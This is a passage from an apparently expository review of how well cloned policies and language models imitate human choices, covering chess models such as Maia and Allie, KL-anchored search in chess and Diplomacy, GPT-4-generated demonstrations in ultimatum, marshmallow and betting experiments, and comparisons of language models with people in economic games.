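Time pressure has a separate effect on how people play. Earlier Maia models excluded moves made with little time left, whereas Dziwniel and Lu kept them and gave their network both players' remaining time and the recent pace of play. Compared with the engine's best move, people lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than a twentieth. A nearly identical network without clock information learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it played too weakly when people had more than half their time left and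 15 centipawns too strongly when they had less than a twentieth.

Changing only the clock information on the same boards had a similar effect. In positions where people were nearly out of time, they made serious mistakes on 11.6 per cent of moves and the model on 11.4 per cent. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the model's input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

### The right move or the right spread of moves?

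All the accuracy figures above count how often the model's most likely move is the one the person played. In the example of the $2 offer, a policy that refuses 70 per cent of the time and one that always refuses would both score 70 per cent, because refusal is the most likely action under each. Only the first has good distributional fidelity, meaning that the spread of its choices matches the human spread. Log-likelihood distinguishes the two policies, because the second gives the three acceptances a probability of zero and so has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. To reproduce the human spread, a simulation should sample actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

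Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found that a model can match fewer of a player's moves even as its overall distribution of moves gets closer to the player's. They adapted Maia-2 to each of 16 famous players and then added search. Search cut the share of matched moves from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but it also reduced the distance between the model's distribution of moves and the player's from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. By the same measure, two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart.

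This distance is a crude measure of style. Sogliuzzo and colleagues reduced every move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells and compared how many moves fell in each. A model can therefore score well if its overall mix of moves is right, even if it chooses the wrong move in most positions. They also warn that search may have improved the result partly by smoothing the distribution.

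### Why imitators of strong players lose to them

Behavioural cloning can produce a player weaker than the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether cloned players match human strength by having versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Without search, Allie was roughly even with opponents rated below 2100 when set to their level, but against opponents rated 2500 it performed like a player rated 2136. Setting it to 2500 and having it always play its most likely move raised this only to 2260.

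The gap can reverse at the lowest skill levels. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the weakest Maia seems to outperform the players it imitates when it sticks closely to its most likely moves. Weak players make different mistakes from one another, so their most common move is often better than a typical player's choice.

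Strong players also calculate. A network that chooses moves without searching ahead can learn which moves look natural to an expert, but may miss the concrete reason an expert rejects one. One such mistake can lose a game even if the other 40 moves are excellent, so slightly less accurate play can be much weaker. Players who faced Allie complained about its late blunders, which might also be a sign of compounding error. But on recorded games, its predictions became more accurate towards the end. Zhang and colleagues caution that the players knew they were facing a program.

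Carlson provides more direct evidence that calculation matters. He left Maia-3 unchanged and trained a small second network to adjust its probabilities, using Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves Maia-3 rated most likely. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent on fast games by players rated above 3000. A smaller comparison with and without the evaluations showed that the gain from including them grew steadily with rating above 2800. The gains were largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player had chosen Stockfish's preferred move instead. The results for players above 3000 come from only 105 people, but similar tests in the board game Go found a benefit from search for professionals and almost none for amateurs.

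### Maximising reward without leaving human play

Search can make a clone stronger, but unrestricted search leads back to an engine that plays unlike people. Jacob and colleagues handled this with a penalty. In their method, called piKL, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected reward, πᵢ is the player's own policy and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. The anchor policy τᵢ is a clone of human play, and λᵢ sets the size of the penalty for departing from it. The departure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

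D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

The penalty is zero when the player's policy is the same as the anchor's, and infinite if the player uses an action that the anchor never takes. The player imitates the anchor when λ is very large, because the penalty dominates, and mostly maximises reward when λ is close to zero.

For a single decision, with the other players' behaviour fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

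π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected reward from action a. If the anchor treats all actions equally, this is the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 1/λ. With a human anchor, the agent starts from human habits and shifts towards actions that earn more.

Whether that shift makes the agent more human-like depends on the reward. Chess players want to win, so rewarding wins can correct a clone's blunders much as a strong player's calculation would. In the ultimatum game, money is the wrong reward for many responders. If the anchor accepts $2 30 per cent of the time, an agent rewarded in money accepts it 34 per cent of the time at λ = 10 and 76 per cent at λ = 1. Rewarding money therefore makes this clone less human-like, unless the modeller also adds something like a fairness term.

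For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and approximately solves a closely related problem. A constant in the search controls how strongly it favours moves that the human model considers likely. They applied it to three versions of Maia, each predicting players in its own rating band:

| Weight on the human model | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
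|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

A little search made every version of Maia more accurate. For versions that imitated stronger players, search helped more and the best weight on the human model was lower. Most settings that made Maia 1900 more accurate also made it stronger, and some won more than 90 per cent of games against the version without search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less accurate. The weight on the human model may explain the difference, since accuracy also fell here when that weight was too low.

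Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method against people, which Jacob and colleagues did not do with their chess agents. They let Allie search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. Against opponents rated 2500, it then performed at 2528 instead of 2136, and across all levels its strength was within 49 points of its opponents' on average. Its share of matched moves rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, so the usual accuracy score barely reflected a gain of nearly 400 points against the strongest players.

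### Anchored agents in Diplomacy

Tree search of this kind does not work in Diplomacy, where all seven players move at once. Jacob and colleagues instead used a procedure that repeatedly adjusts each player's policy in response to the others', with the same penalty for departing from the cloned policy. In the version of the game without messages, their agent predicted human moves as well as the cloned policy did and played much better.

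Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into reinforcement learning. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play how good each position was if everyone continued to play in a partly human way. They drew each player's penalty at random from a range, so that some simulated players stayed close to human habits and others pursued reward more freely. In real games, the agent modelled the other players with this range of penalties but used a small penalty for itself.

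Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent close to human play. One agent first learned to imitate human players and then trained by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. It predicted human moves less accurately as training went on. A version of Diplodocus with a larger penalty kept its predictions accurate while becoming much stronger.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent, ranking first and third among the 43 people and agents that played at least five games. An agent trained to play as well as possible against the clone averaged 23 per cent and came sixth. DORA, the type of self-play agent that had done poorly among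 agents built from human data, averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd.

Each agent played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The tournament also measured how well the agents played with people, not how closely they imitated them. Diplodocus is designed to play better than its model of a typical person, so a researcher simulating ordinary players would need that model rather than the agent.

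### A clone of everyone may resemble no one

A clone trained on many people's choices learns how often each action occurs in the group, but not which choices the same person makes. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt proposed, 70 per cent of responders refuse $2 out of $10 and 40 per cent refuse $3. A clone that learned these two rates and answered each offer independently would accept $2 but refuse $3 in 12 per cent of cases. Nobody in that population would do this, because anyone willing to take $2 would also take $3.

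Giving the model a person's earlier choices can help, as it does in chess. Training it on one individual can help too, though this also requires data. Carlson cites earlier work in which retraining Maia on a single player improved accuracy by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games. Newer methods learn a few numbers that describe how a person differs from others of similar strength. In Carlson's tests, this began to help after about 60 moves, or two games, but the gains were small.

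Accurate models of individuals may also fail to reproduce what happens when those individuals meet. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite chess players using only their games against other people, then had the models play each other and compared their games with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method mainly improved the match in wins, draws and losses. Another brought the choice of openings much closer to the real games but had little effect on who won. The models carried some information about each person, since the correct assignment of models to players matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. Combining the two methods improved both measures, but Hanna devised the combination after seeing the initial findings.

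### Few situations have as many records as chess

Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million games and still found that the supply of human games was the main limit. Doubling the size of the network barely helped. Social experiments are much smaller, and even the pooled public goods games from Burton-Chellew and West had fewer than 18,000 participants.

Imitating play in a very simple game takes few records. With a hundred answers to each whole-dollar offer in a $10 ultimatum game, a researcher could estimate every refusal rate to within about ten percentage points. But an eight-round prisoner's dilemma has 16,384 possible histories before the last round, and most would never appear in an ordinary experiment. Social experiments, unlike chess, can also differ in their stakes, multiplier, wording or the relationship between the players, so records from one version may be of little use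 for predicting play in another. The difficulty of collecting human data for each new situation is one reason Coletta and colleagues used synthetic demonstrations from a language model.

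## Can a language model supply the demonstrations instead?

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it about people who haggle, gamble, wait and put things off. If it can continue a story about someone offered $2 out of $10 with a choice a real person might have made, its answers could replace recorded choices. A researcher would then describe each situation to the model instead of recruiting people to play it.

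### Simulated participants

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) used language models to simulate people playing the ultimatum game. They described a split of $10 between two named people and measured the probability that the model would continue with "accept" or "reject". Averaged over 10,000 pairs of names, the largest model they used in this game came close to human acceptance rates, while smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. Acceptance also varied with the gender the names implied. Simulated men offered $2 by a woman accepted 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for simulated women offered $2 by a man. Human studies have also found gender differences, but not consistent ones.

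In another test, Aher and colleagues found that newer models answered too accurately to pass for people. Most simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium. The researchers called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from training models to be truthful.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) argues that a language model can stand in for people. It describes such models as "implicit computational models of humans" because developers train them on human writing and design them to respond much as a person would. In an updated version of the paper, however, four newer models divided money quite differently from the participants in a well-known experiment, even though the models' training data almost certainly included that experiment. The models behaved more like a particular type of person, such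 as someone who cares only about fairness, when the prompt specified that type.

### Turning answers into a policy

Both projects queried the model whenever they needed an answer. In 2024, Coletta and colleagues at J.P. Morgan proposed collecting a few answers and training a separate policy on them. They objected to using reinforcement learning directly because designing a reward that produces a particular human behaviour is difficult, training takes a lot of data, and exponential discounting cannot produce preference reversals. Like Horton, they assumed that a language model is an implicit model of people.

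The method gives GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, a description of a situation and a sentence to complete, such as "Jerry decides to". It repeats this ten times and converts each answer into an action. Kernel density estimation, a smoothing method, then turns the ten actions into a distribution h(a | s), the estimated probability of action a in situation s. With only two possible actions, this is little more than counting how often each one occurs.

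A small neural network takes the situation as input and gives each action a score. The Boltzmann rule turns the scores into the policy's probabilities, n(a | s), and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

Σₐ [h(a | s) − n(a | s)]²

If GPT-4 accepts $2 in two answers out of ten, the squared error is smallest when the policy accepts 20 per cent of the time. Maximising the log-likelihood of the answers would give the same policy, but squared error penalises a policy less for never making a rare choice.

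The sampling settings limit how faithful the spread of choices can be. Coletta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the model's word probabilities and rescales them, making likely words more likely. A word with a 70 per cent chance against a single alternative rises to 84 per cent. Ten answers are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, since two acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 51 per cent.

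If the demonstrations don't cover some situations, Coletta and colleagues suggest training the policy by reinforcement learning first and then by imitation. In those situations, though, the policy would behave in the way they wanted to avoid.

### Jerry and the $10

For the ultimatum game, Coletta and colleagues created two responders. The prompt for one was "Impersonate a human called Jerry", and the prompt for the other described Jerry as someone "who cares a lot about fairness". GPT-4 then had to decide for Jerry whether to accept each whole-dollar offer out of $10. Its answers also determine what a proposer would earn on average:

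| Offer to Jerry | "Human" Jerry accepts | Proposer earns | "Fair" Jerry accepts | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $1 | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $2 | 20% | $1.60 | 0% | $0 |
| $3 | 90% | $6.30 | 0% | $0 |
| $4 | 100% | $6.00 | 0% | $0 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 40% | $2.00 |
| $6 to $9 | 100% | $4.00 to $1.00 | 0% | $0 |
| $10 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |

The raw answers contain one refusal of $4 by the "human" Jerry, so his acceptance rate for $4 should be 90 per cent. This correction doesn't change the best offer to him, which is $3.

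Coletta and colleagues nevertheless report that a proposer rewarded in money settled on offering the "human" responder $2. That would be the better choice only if the responder accepted $2 at least 79 per cent of the time, about four times as often as GPT-4 did. Perhaps the trained responder did not match the demonstrations, or the proposer had not finished learning. Either way, the reported $8 and $2 split does not follow from GPT-4's answers.

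The answers are closer to human behaviour than the split is. In the studies Coletta and colleagues use for comparison, people often refuse offers below 30 per cent of the money, and GPT-4 also refused $2 most of the time. But its acceptance rate jumped from 20 per cent at $2 to 90 per cent at $3, as though a single person with a fairly firm threshold had given nearly all the answers. In Fehr and Schmidt's mixed population, the rate rises more gradually, from 30 per cent at $2 to 90 per cent at $4.

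The "fair" Jerry is much stranger. He refuses most even splits and every offer of $6 to $9, but always accepts an offer of the full $10. Someone who dislikes being ahead might refuse $6, but would then have even more reason to refuse $10. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, refusing $6 requires a guilt weight above 3, while accepting $10 requires a weight of at most 1.

Coletta and colleagues call the acceptance of $10 surprising. In their main results, however, this responder appears to work well, because the proposer learns to offer about half. These acceptance rates would lead it to do so, since $5 is the only offer that earns it anything. Once the proposer has learned this, it rarely makes the offers that would reveal the responder's odd behaviour.

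### Waiting for a second candy

In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, a child can have one treat now or wait and get two. Coletta and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of a child called Janice, changed her age, and offered her one candy now or two after either two hours or 15 minutes. The share of answers in which she waited was:

| Janice's age | Two hours | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
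| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the discount factor also makes a reinforcement-learning agent take the single candy. Coletta and colleagues point out that nobody knows which discount factor corresponds to a two-year-old, whereas a prompt can include the age. This is convenient, but the language model's answers still have to be accurate for that age.

They compared the results with a 1970 study by Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen of 32 nursery-school children aged three or older. Most of the children did not wait when they could see both rewards, but about 75 per cent waited when they could see neither. The prompt leaves out whether Janice can see the candy, so it is unclear which result hers should match. A three-year-old Janice who waits 15 minutes in 80 per cent of answers resembles the children who could not see the rewards, and one who waits two hours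 in 20 per cent of answers resembles those who could.

The main experiment used a two-hour wait, although the original wait was usually 15 minutes. Coletta and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater patience at 15 minutes may reflect changes in children's preferences over 50 years. They also doubt that a real two-year-old could tell 15 minutes from two hours. A researcher with this much freedom over the wording could adjust a prompt until the model gives the expected answer. Aher and colleagues guarded against this by revising their prompts only to get more answers in a valid format, and testing their hypotheses afterwards.

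### Betting again after a win or a loss

The third experiment used the double-or-nothing bet, in which the winner or loser of a $5 bet can propose a second one that favours the winner. The prompts asked GPT-4 to play "an average human" in each role. Coletta and colleagues compared its answers with their agent whose reward followed prospect theory:

| Winner's chance of winning again | GPT-4 accepts as winner | Prospect theory, winner | GPT-4 accepts as loser | Prospect theory, loser |
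|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | declines | 100% | accepts |
| 60% | 50% | declines | 100% | accepts |
| 70% | 100% | declines | 60% | declines |
| 80% | 100% | accepts | 0% | declines |
| 90% | 100% | accepts | 0% | declines |

GPT-4's answers move in the right direction in both roles. As the loser, it takes bets that an agent maximising average money would refuse. Its choices differ most from those the theory predicts at 70 per cent. Under the theory, the winner's bet is worth 4.05 and keeping the $5 is worth 4.12, so the winner narrowly declines, but GPT-4 accepted every time. At 60 per cent, GPT-4 accepted the winner's bet in half of its answers, although Coletta and colleagues describe the imitating policy as unwilling to take it.

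When the theory values the options almost equally, a person's departure from it would be easy to excuse. The larger problem is that the comparison uses a formula fitted to other gambles instead of data from people making this bet. The prompt's wording also contributes to the result. It describes the loser's second bet as a chance to "recover your loss", which encourages GPT-4 to judge the outcome against what the loser had before the first bet. In prospect theory, this reference point is what makes the loser willing to take a bad bet.

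GPT-4 sometimes declined the winner's favourable bet even when the prompt asked for a "rational human". Coletta and colleagues suggest this is because society has come to regard low-risk choices as good decisions, but the instruction may equally have had little effect.

### A student who never sees the costs

In the last experiment, a student has four days to write a report, and each day's film is better than the last. GPT-4 had to "impersonate a student" who loves films and has a grade point average of 1, 3 or 4.5, then complete a sentence with the day the student writes the report. It was more likely to choose day 1 when the student had higher grades. The reinforcement-learning agent, which did not discount future rewards, always wrote on day 1.

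The agent and GPT-4 were solving different problems. The agent's reward assigned a number to each missed film and to the finished report. GPT-4's prompt contained none of these numbers, only the information that the films got better. Coletta and colleagues plot lower rewards for policies based on students with lower grades, but they calculate those rewards using numbers that GPT-4 never received.

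A late report is also weak evidence of a preference reversal, since an exponential agent can finish late without breaking a plan. Each answer gives one day and doesn't include what the student had planned. Detecting a broken plan would have required asking for a plan on day 1 and asking again on each later day.

Coletta and colleagues cite human evidence from a study of 379 psychology students, in which procrastination was associated with lower grades. But their prompt describes the grade average as a measure of the student's commitment to academic work, which is close to an instruction to make students with low grades finish late. With a ten-day deadline, simulated students with higher grades were still less likely to leave the report to the last day, but they were no longer more likely to write it on the first day. GPT-4 mostly chose days in the middle. They suspect that it could not reason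 over the longer period.

### Remembering experiments or predicting people?

GPT-4's training data probably included many descriptions of the ultimatum game and the marshmallow test. Coletta and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, because drawing on records of what people did makes a model of people more faithful. That is reasonable for reproducing an old experiment. But synthetic demonstrations are most useful where nobody has collected human data, and there the training data contains no results to draw on. Coletta and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can trust the model's answers in unseen scenarios.

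They checked by changing the marshmallow prompt. A five-year-old Janice, who would normally wait two hours for two candies, took the single candy when the later reward was two bitter melons or when the wait for two candies was two years. These answers are sensible and do not simply repeat the original finding.

Other changes produced failures. When Janice disliked bitter tastes and could have one bitter melon now or two in two hours, she waited, hoping that someone would swap them for something sweet. She was also willing to wait two months for a second candy. Coletta and colleagues attribute these failures to hallucination and poor handling of numbers. The checks use only a few example answers, so they cannot show how often either kind of response occurs.

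Horton and colleagues tested for memorisation more systematically with a question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the story with ten others, and had GPT-4 write ten more intended to change the answers. In the new stories, simulated left-wing respondents never judged the price rises fairer than simulated right-wing respondents did. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on the snow shovel story, though a model could still have learned from other texts what people with each political label tend to think.

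*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that language models can become biased by training on studies that document human bias. If so, GPT-4's choices might match prospect theory because its training data describes the theory, and the match would be little evidence of how well GPT-4 would predict people's choices in a new kind of gamble.

Language models can also match people's average choices while learning differently from them. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models learning from experience made human-like choices overall, but did so by relying heavily on the most recent outcomes. A policy trained on such answers could match the human average and still respond unlike a person to a particular sequence of wins and losses.

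Coletta and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Small changes in wording can affect the answers, the researcher's biases can enter through the prompt, and details such as age, gender or ethnicity may bring in stereotypes from the training data. Judging whether an answer is human enough can require an expert, which brings back some of the cost the method was supposed to remove.

### Why train a separate policy?

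Skipping the imitation step and asking the language model for every decision quickly becomes impractical in a large simulation. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *GenWorld* that 200,000 simulated residents, each making a decision every 15 minutes, would need 19.2 million language model calls per simulated day.

*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a language model with a small network trained on its decisions, using a simulation covering 102 days. Running the simulation with the language model took 203,100 calls and about 93 minutes. Training the network took another 28 minutes, so it saved nothing on the first run. Each later run took about two minutes and needed no calls. The network therefore saves time and calls only when the simulation is repeated, which researchers usually want to do to vary its conditions.

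A separate policy is also easier to inspect. From the table of Jerry's answers alone, a researcher can see that the "fair" responder refuses $6 before building a simulation around him. If a language model made each decision during the simulation, the researcher might notice only that bargaining sometimes failed.

Once saved, the policy also keeps giving the same probabilities. Coletta and colleagues note that developers keep updating language models and adding guardrails, which may make old answers impossible to reproduce. For example, the first version of Horton and colleagues' work used GPT-3 models that OpenAI has since retired.

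Modelling a responder in the ultimatum game does not require a neural network. The game has 11 offers and two possible answers, so a list of 11 acceptance rates describes a responder completely. Larger games have too many situations for such a list.

A fixed policy can also go out of date. *APS* (2026) observes that a network trained to replace a language model generally needs new answers and more training when the prompt, the population or the language model changes. The network in its example learned from 8 million labelled decisions and then simulated 10 million agents. Every agent took the network's most likely outcome at each step, which removed much of the variation that sampling would have kept.

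### Later uses

Large simulations had already begun to use the same language model decision for multiple agents. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) introduced "archetypes", in which one query can determine the behaviour of a whole group, and used them to simulate the COVID-19 pandemic in New York City with millions of agents. This reduces the number of queries but loses differences between the people in each group.

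Li and colleagues simulated 196,608 residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan, using a language model's answers stored in lookup tables. They sorted people and circumstances into broad categories, then repeatedly asked the model to score each possible activity from 0 to 10. They averaged the scores and rescaled them into probabilities, which need not match how often the model would choose each activity. Average scores of 10 and 5, for example, become probabilities of two thirds and one third, even if the model would have picked the first activity every time. For situations missing from the tables, the simulation uses broader categories or a cautious default. Li and colleagues present the result as infrastructure for research and leave calibrated forecasts of traffic or evacuations to future work.

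A very small policy can replace the language model when only the overall result matters. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaced the language model in EconAgent, a simulated economy, with a 12-parameter policy that sets each household's chance of working and how much it spends. Fitting such policies takes a few hundred to a few thousand answers from the language model, which cost a few dollars, and the simulation can run on a laptop.

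Because this policy represents an average household, it works best when everyone reacts to the same information, such as the inflation rate. In that case, the error shrinks as the number of households grows. When each household instead misread the information in its own way, the error in the work decision stayed at about 0.018 whether there were 100 households or 3,200. Itkin also found that the simulation's accounting produces one of EconAgent's best-known successes, a realistic link between output and unemployment. The link appears whatever rule the households use, so reproducing it is not evidence that they make decisions as humans do.

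These tests mainly measure how well a small policy copies a language model, and an exact copy would repeat every mistake the language model makes about people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested their policies with real people. In their game, a pedestrian and a driver adjust their speeds as they approach a crossing. Each loses points for changing speed, the first to cross gains points, and both lose many points if they collide. A language model is too slow for these encounters, which last about six seconds, so the researchers trained small networks to copy its decisions.

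When the prompt only described the game, the policy trained on the language model's answers was a poor partner. Yang and colleagues then examined 3,456 encounters between people and added three principles to the prompt: make the outcome predictable, yield when the other player pushes ahead, and respect whoever has the advantage. The policy trained on the new answers earned nearly four times as many points with human partners as the original policy did, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people earned together. It also outscored policies cloned from the human encounters when the policies played one another. Because it coordinates better than ordinary people do, it is a worse model of an ordinary pedestrian or driver.

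The cloned policy trained only on the smoothest human encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the policy never having learned to recover when coordination began to fail. A researcher who discards clumsy-looking synthetic demonstrations could cause the same problem.

Newer systems called "decision models" may make the imitation step unnecessary in some games. They take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each in a single pass, so a researcher does not have to estimate probabilities from ten sampled answers. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that the four strongest decision models were about ten times faster than the fastest language model in the study, and could be more than a hundred times cheaper.

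Across five economic games, including the ultimatum game, those four models came significantly closer than language models to the human spread of choices in 79 of 80 comparisons. Language models were better at giving the most common human answers. Saxena and colleagues had to divide the possible answers into ten bands because decision models cannot produce an amount freely. Such bands would be a serious limit in the ultimatum game, where GPT-4's "human" Jerry went from mostly refusing to mostly accepting within a one-dollar range of offers.

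## Do language models play games as people do?

A policy trained on a language model's answers can resemble people only as closely as those answers do. To check the answers, researchers give a model the rules that people received in an experiment and compare its choices with theirs. The results depend heavily on the model, and developers have since replaced nearly all the models named below. A November 2026 study of matching pennies tested the newest ones.

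### Averages that match

Mei and colleagues produced the best-known favourable result in 2024, when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with records of 88,595 people on MobLab, a platform for economics experiments. They found that the models were on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" (quoted in Teo, 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*). Where the models differed from people, they were more generous and cooperative.

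A model can resemble one random person more easily than it can resemble a population. Suppose 60 per cent of people offer half the money in an ultimatum game. A model that always offers half makes an ordinary choice every time, but a hundred copies of it would never make the offers that the other 40 per cent of people make.

Later models came close to other human averages. In Affonso's April 2026 study, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, close to the human average of 40 per cent. Zheng and colleagues had six models play prisoner's dilemmas of one, two and four rounds. The models cooperated 16 to 24 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 to 21 per cent for people.

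The six models in Zheng and colleagues' average differed widely. In the four-round game, GPT-4o cooperated 47 per cent of the time, Claude 3.7 41 per cent, o1 3 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 2 per cent. Only DeepSeek-V3 came close to the human rate of 21 per cent.

### Guessing too low

Language models often reason further than people in the two-thirds beauty contest. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o in 16 scenarios based on earlier human experiments, collecting 50 answers at a time. The models adjusted sensibly when the rules or the opponents changed, but their play was more sophisticated than that of the original participants. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models guess around 18, compared with 37 for people.

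A guess of 18 is right if the guesses average 27, but the winning number in Nagel's first round was about 25. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to assume more sophisticated competitors than human players do.

All five models still failed to identify a simple strategy for the two-player game, which is to guess 0. This never loses, because the lower of two guesses always wins. If the guesses are 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Most people miss the strategy too. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

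Other studies found models that reason less than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that its agents took between zero and one step of reasoning in the beauty contest, although they moved towards the equilibrium much as people do when the game was repeated.

The 11–20 money request game measures steps of reasoning more directly. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other also gets a $20 bonus. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested many models and found that nearly all the approaches they tried failed to reproduce the human spread of requests. According to Alekseenko and colleagues,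 the models in that study were less sophisticated than people. A researcher therefore can't correct models' answers by assuming that they always reason too far.

There is evidence that later models in one family predict the results of perfect play in board games better than people do. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, returned to the 121 board games whose outcomes people had estimated without playing. For the 78 games with an approximate result for perfect play, people's estimates explained 62 per cent of the variation in those results. GPT-4's estimates explained 38 per cent when it reasoned step by step, o1's 50 per cent, o3's 71 per cent and GPT-5's 82 per cent.

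Agreement with people also rose up to o3 but fell with GPT-5. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to judge more like a perfect player, but found it harder to make GPT-5 judge like a novice. Most of the games were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, the study covers models' judgements about games, not the moves they make in them.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

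Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four developers with and without this kind of reasoning. Each model played each one-shot game 100 times, with these rates of cooperation:

| Ordinary model / reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
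|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but the ordinary models were not human-like to begin with. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. The OpenAI and Google models cooperated far more often than this without reasoning and far less often with it.

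Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps without retraining. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one list ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest, so the steps may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

The same models accepted low offers as responders in the ultimatum game. Their minimum acceptable share averaged 7 to 10 per cent for the OpenAI and Google models and 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas most people refuse a fifth or less. GPT-4o's threshold was 10 per cent, which corresponds to an envy weight of only 0.125 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Yet when GPT-4o decided the split alone, it gave away half the money in 99 per cent of trials, which requires a guilt weight above 0.5. The human averages are 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt, so GPT-4o was more generous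 than the average person and accepted lower offers.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. They could also join a group whose members had further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

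People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and the three other ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4, for o1-mini, and 12.6, for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, so this is weak evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning makes a model more selfish.

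Llama also reached its near-perfect match with people through a different mix of punishments and rewards. People used 166 punishments for every 100 rewards, while Llama used about six. A simulation built on Llama could predict contributions correctly in this experiment but predict poorly what people would do if the experimenter removed the option to reward.

### Different developers, different players

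The 25 newer models that Affonso tested show no single trend towards selfishness. They came from seven developers and played 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with the human average of 37 per cent, but that figure comes from one-shot games, so it is only a rough benchmark for repeated play.

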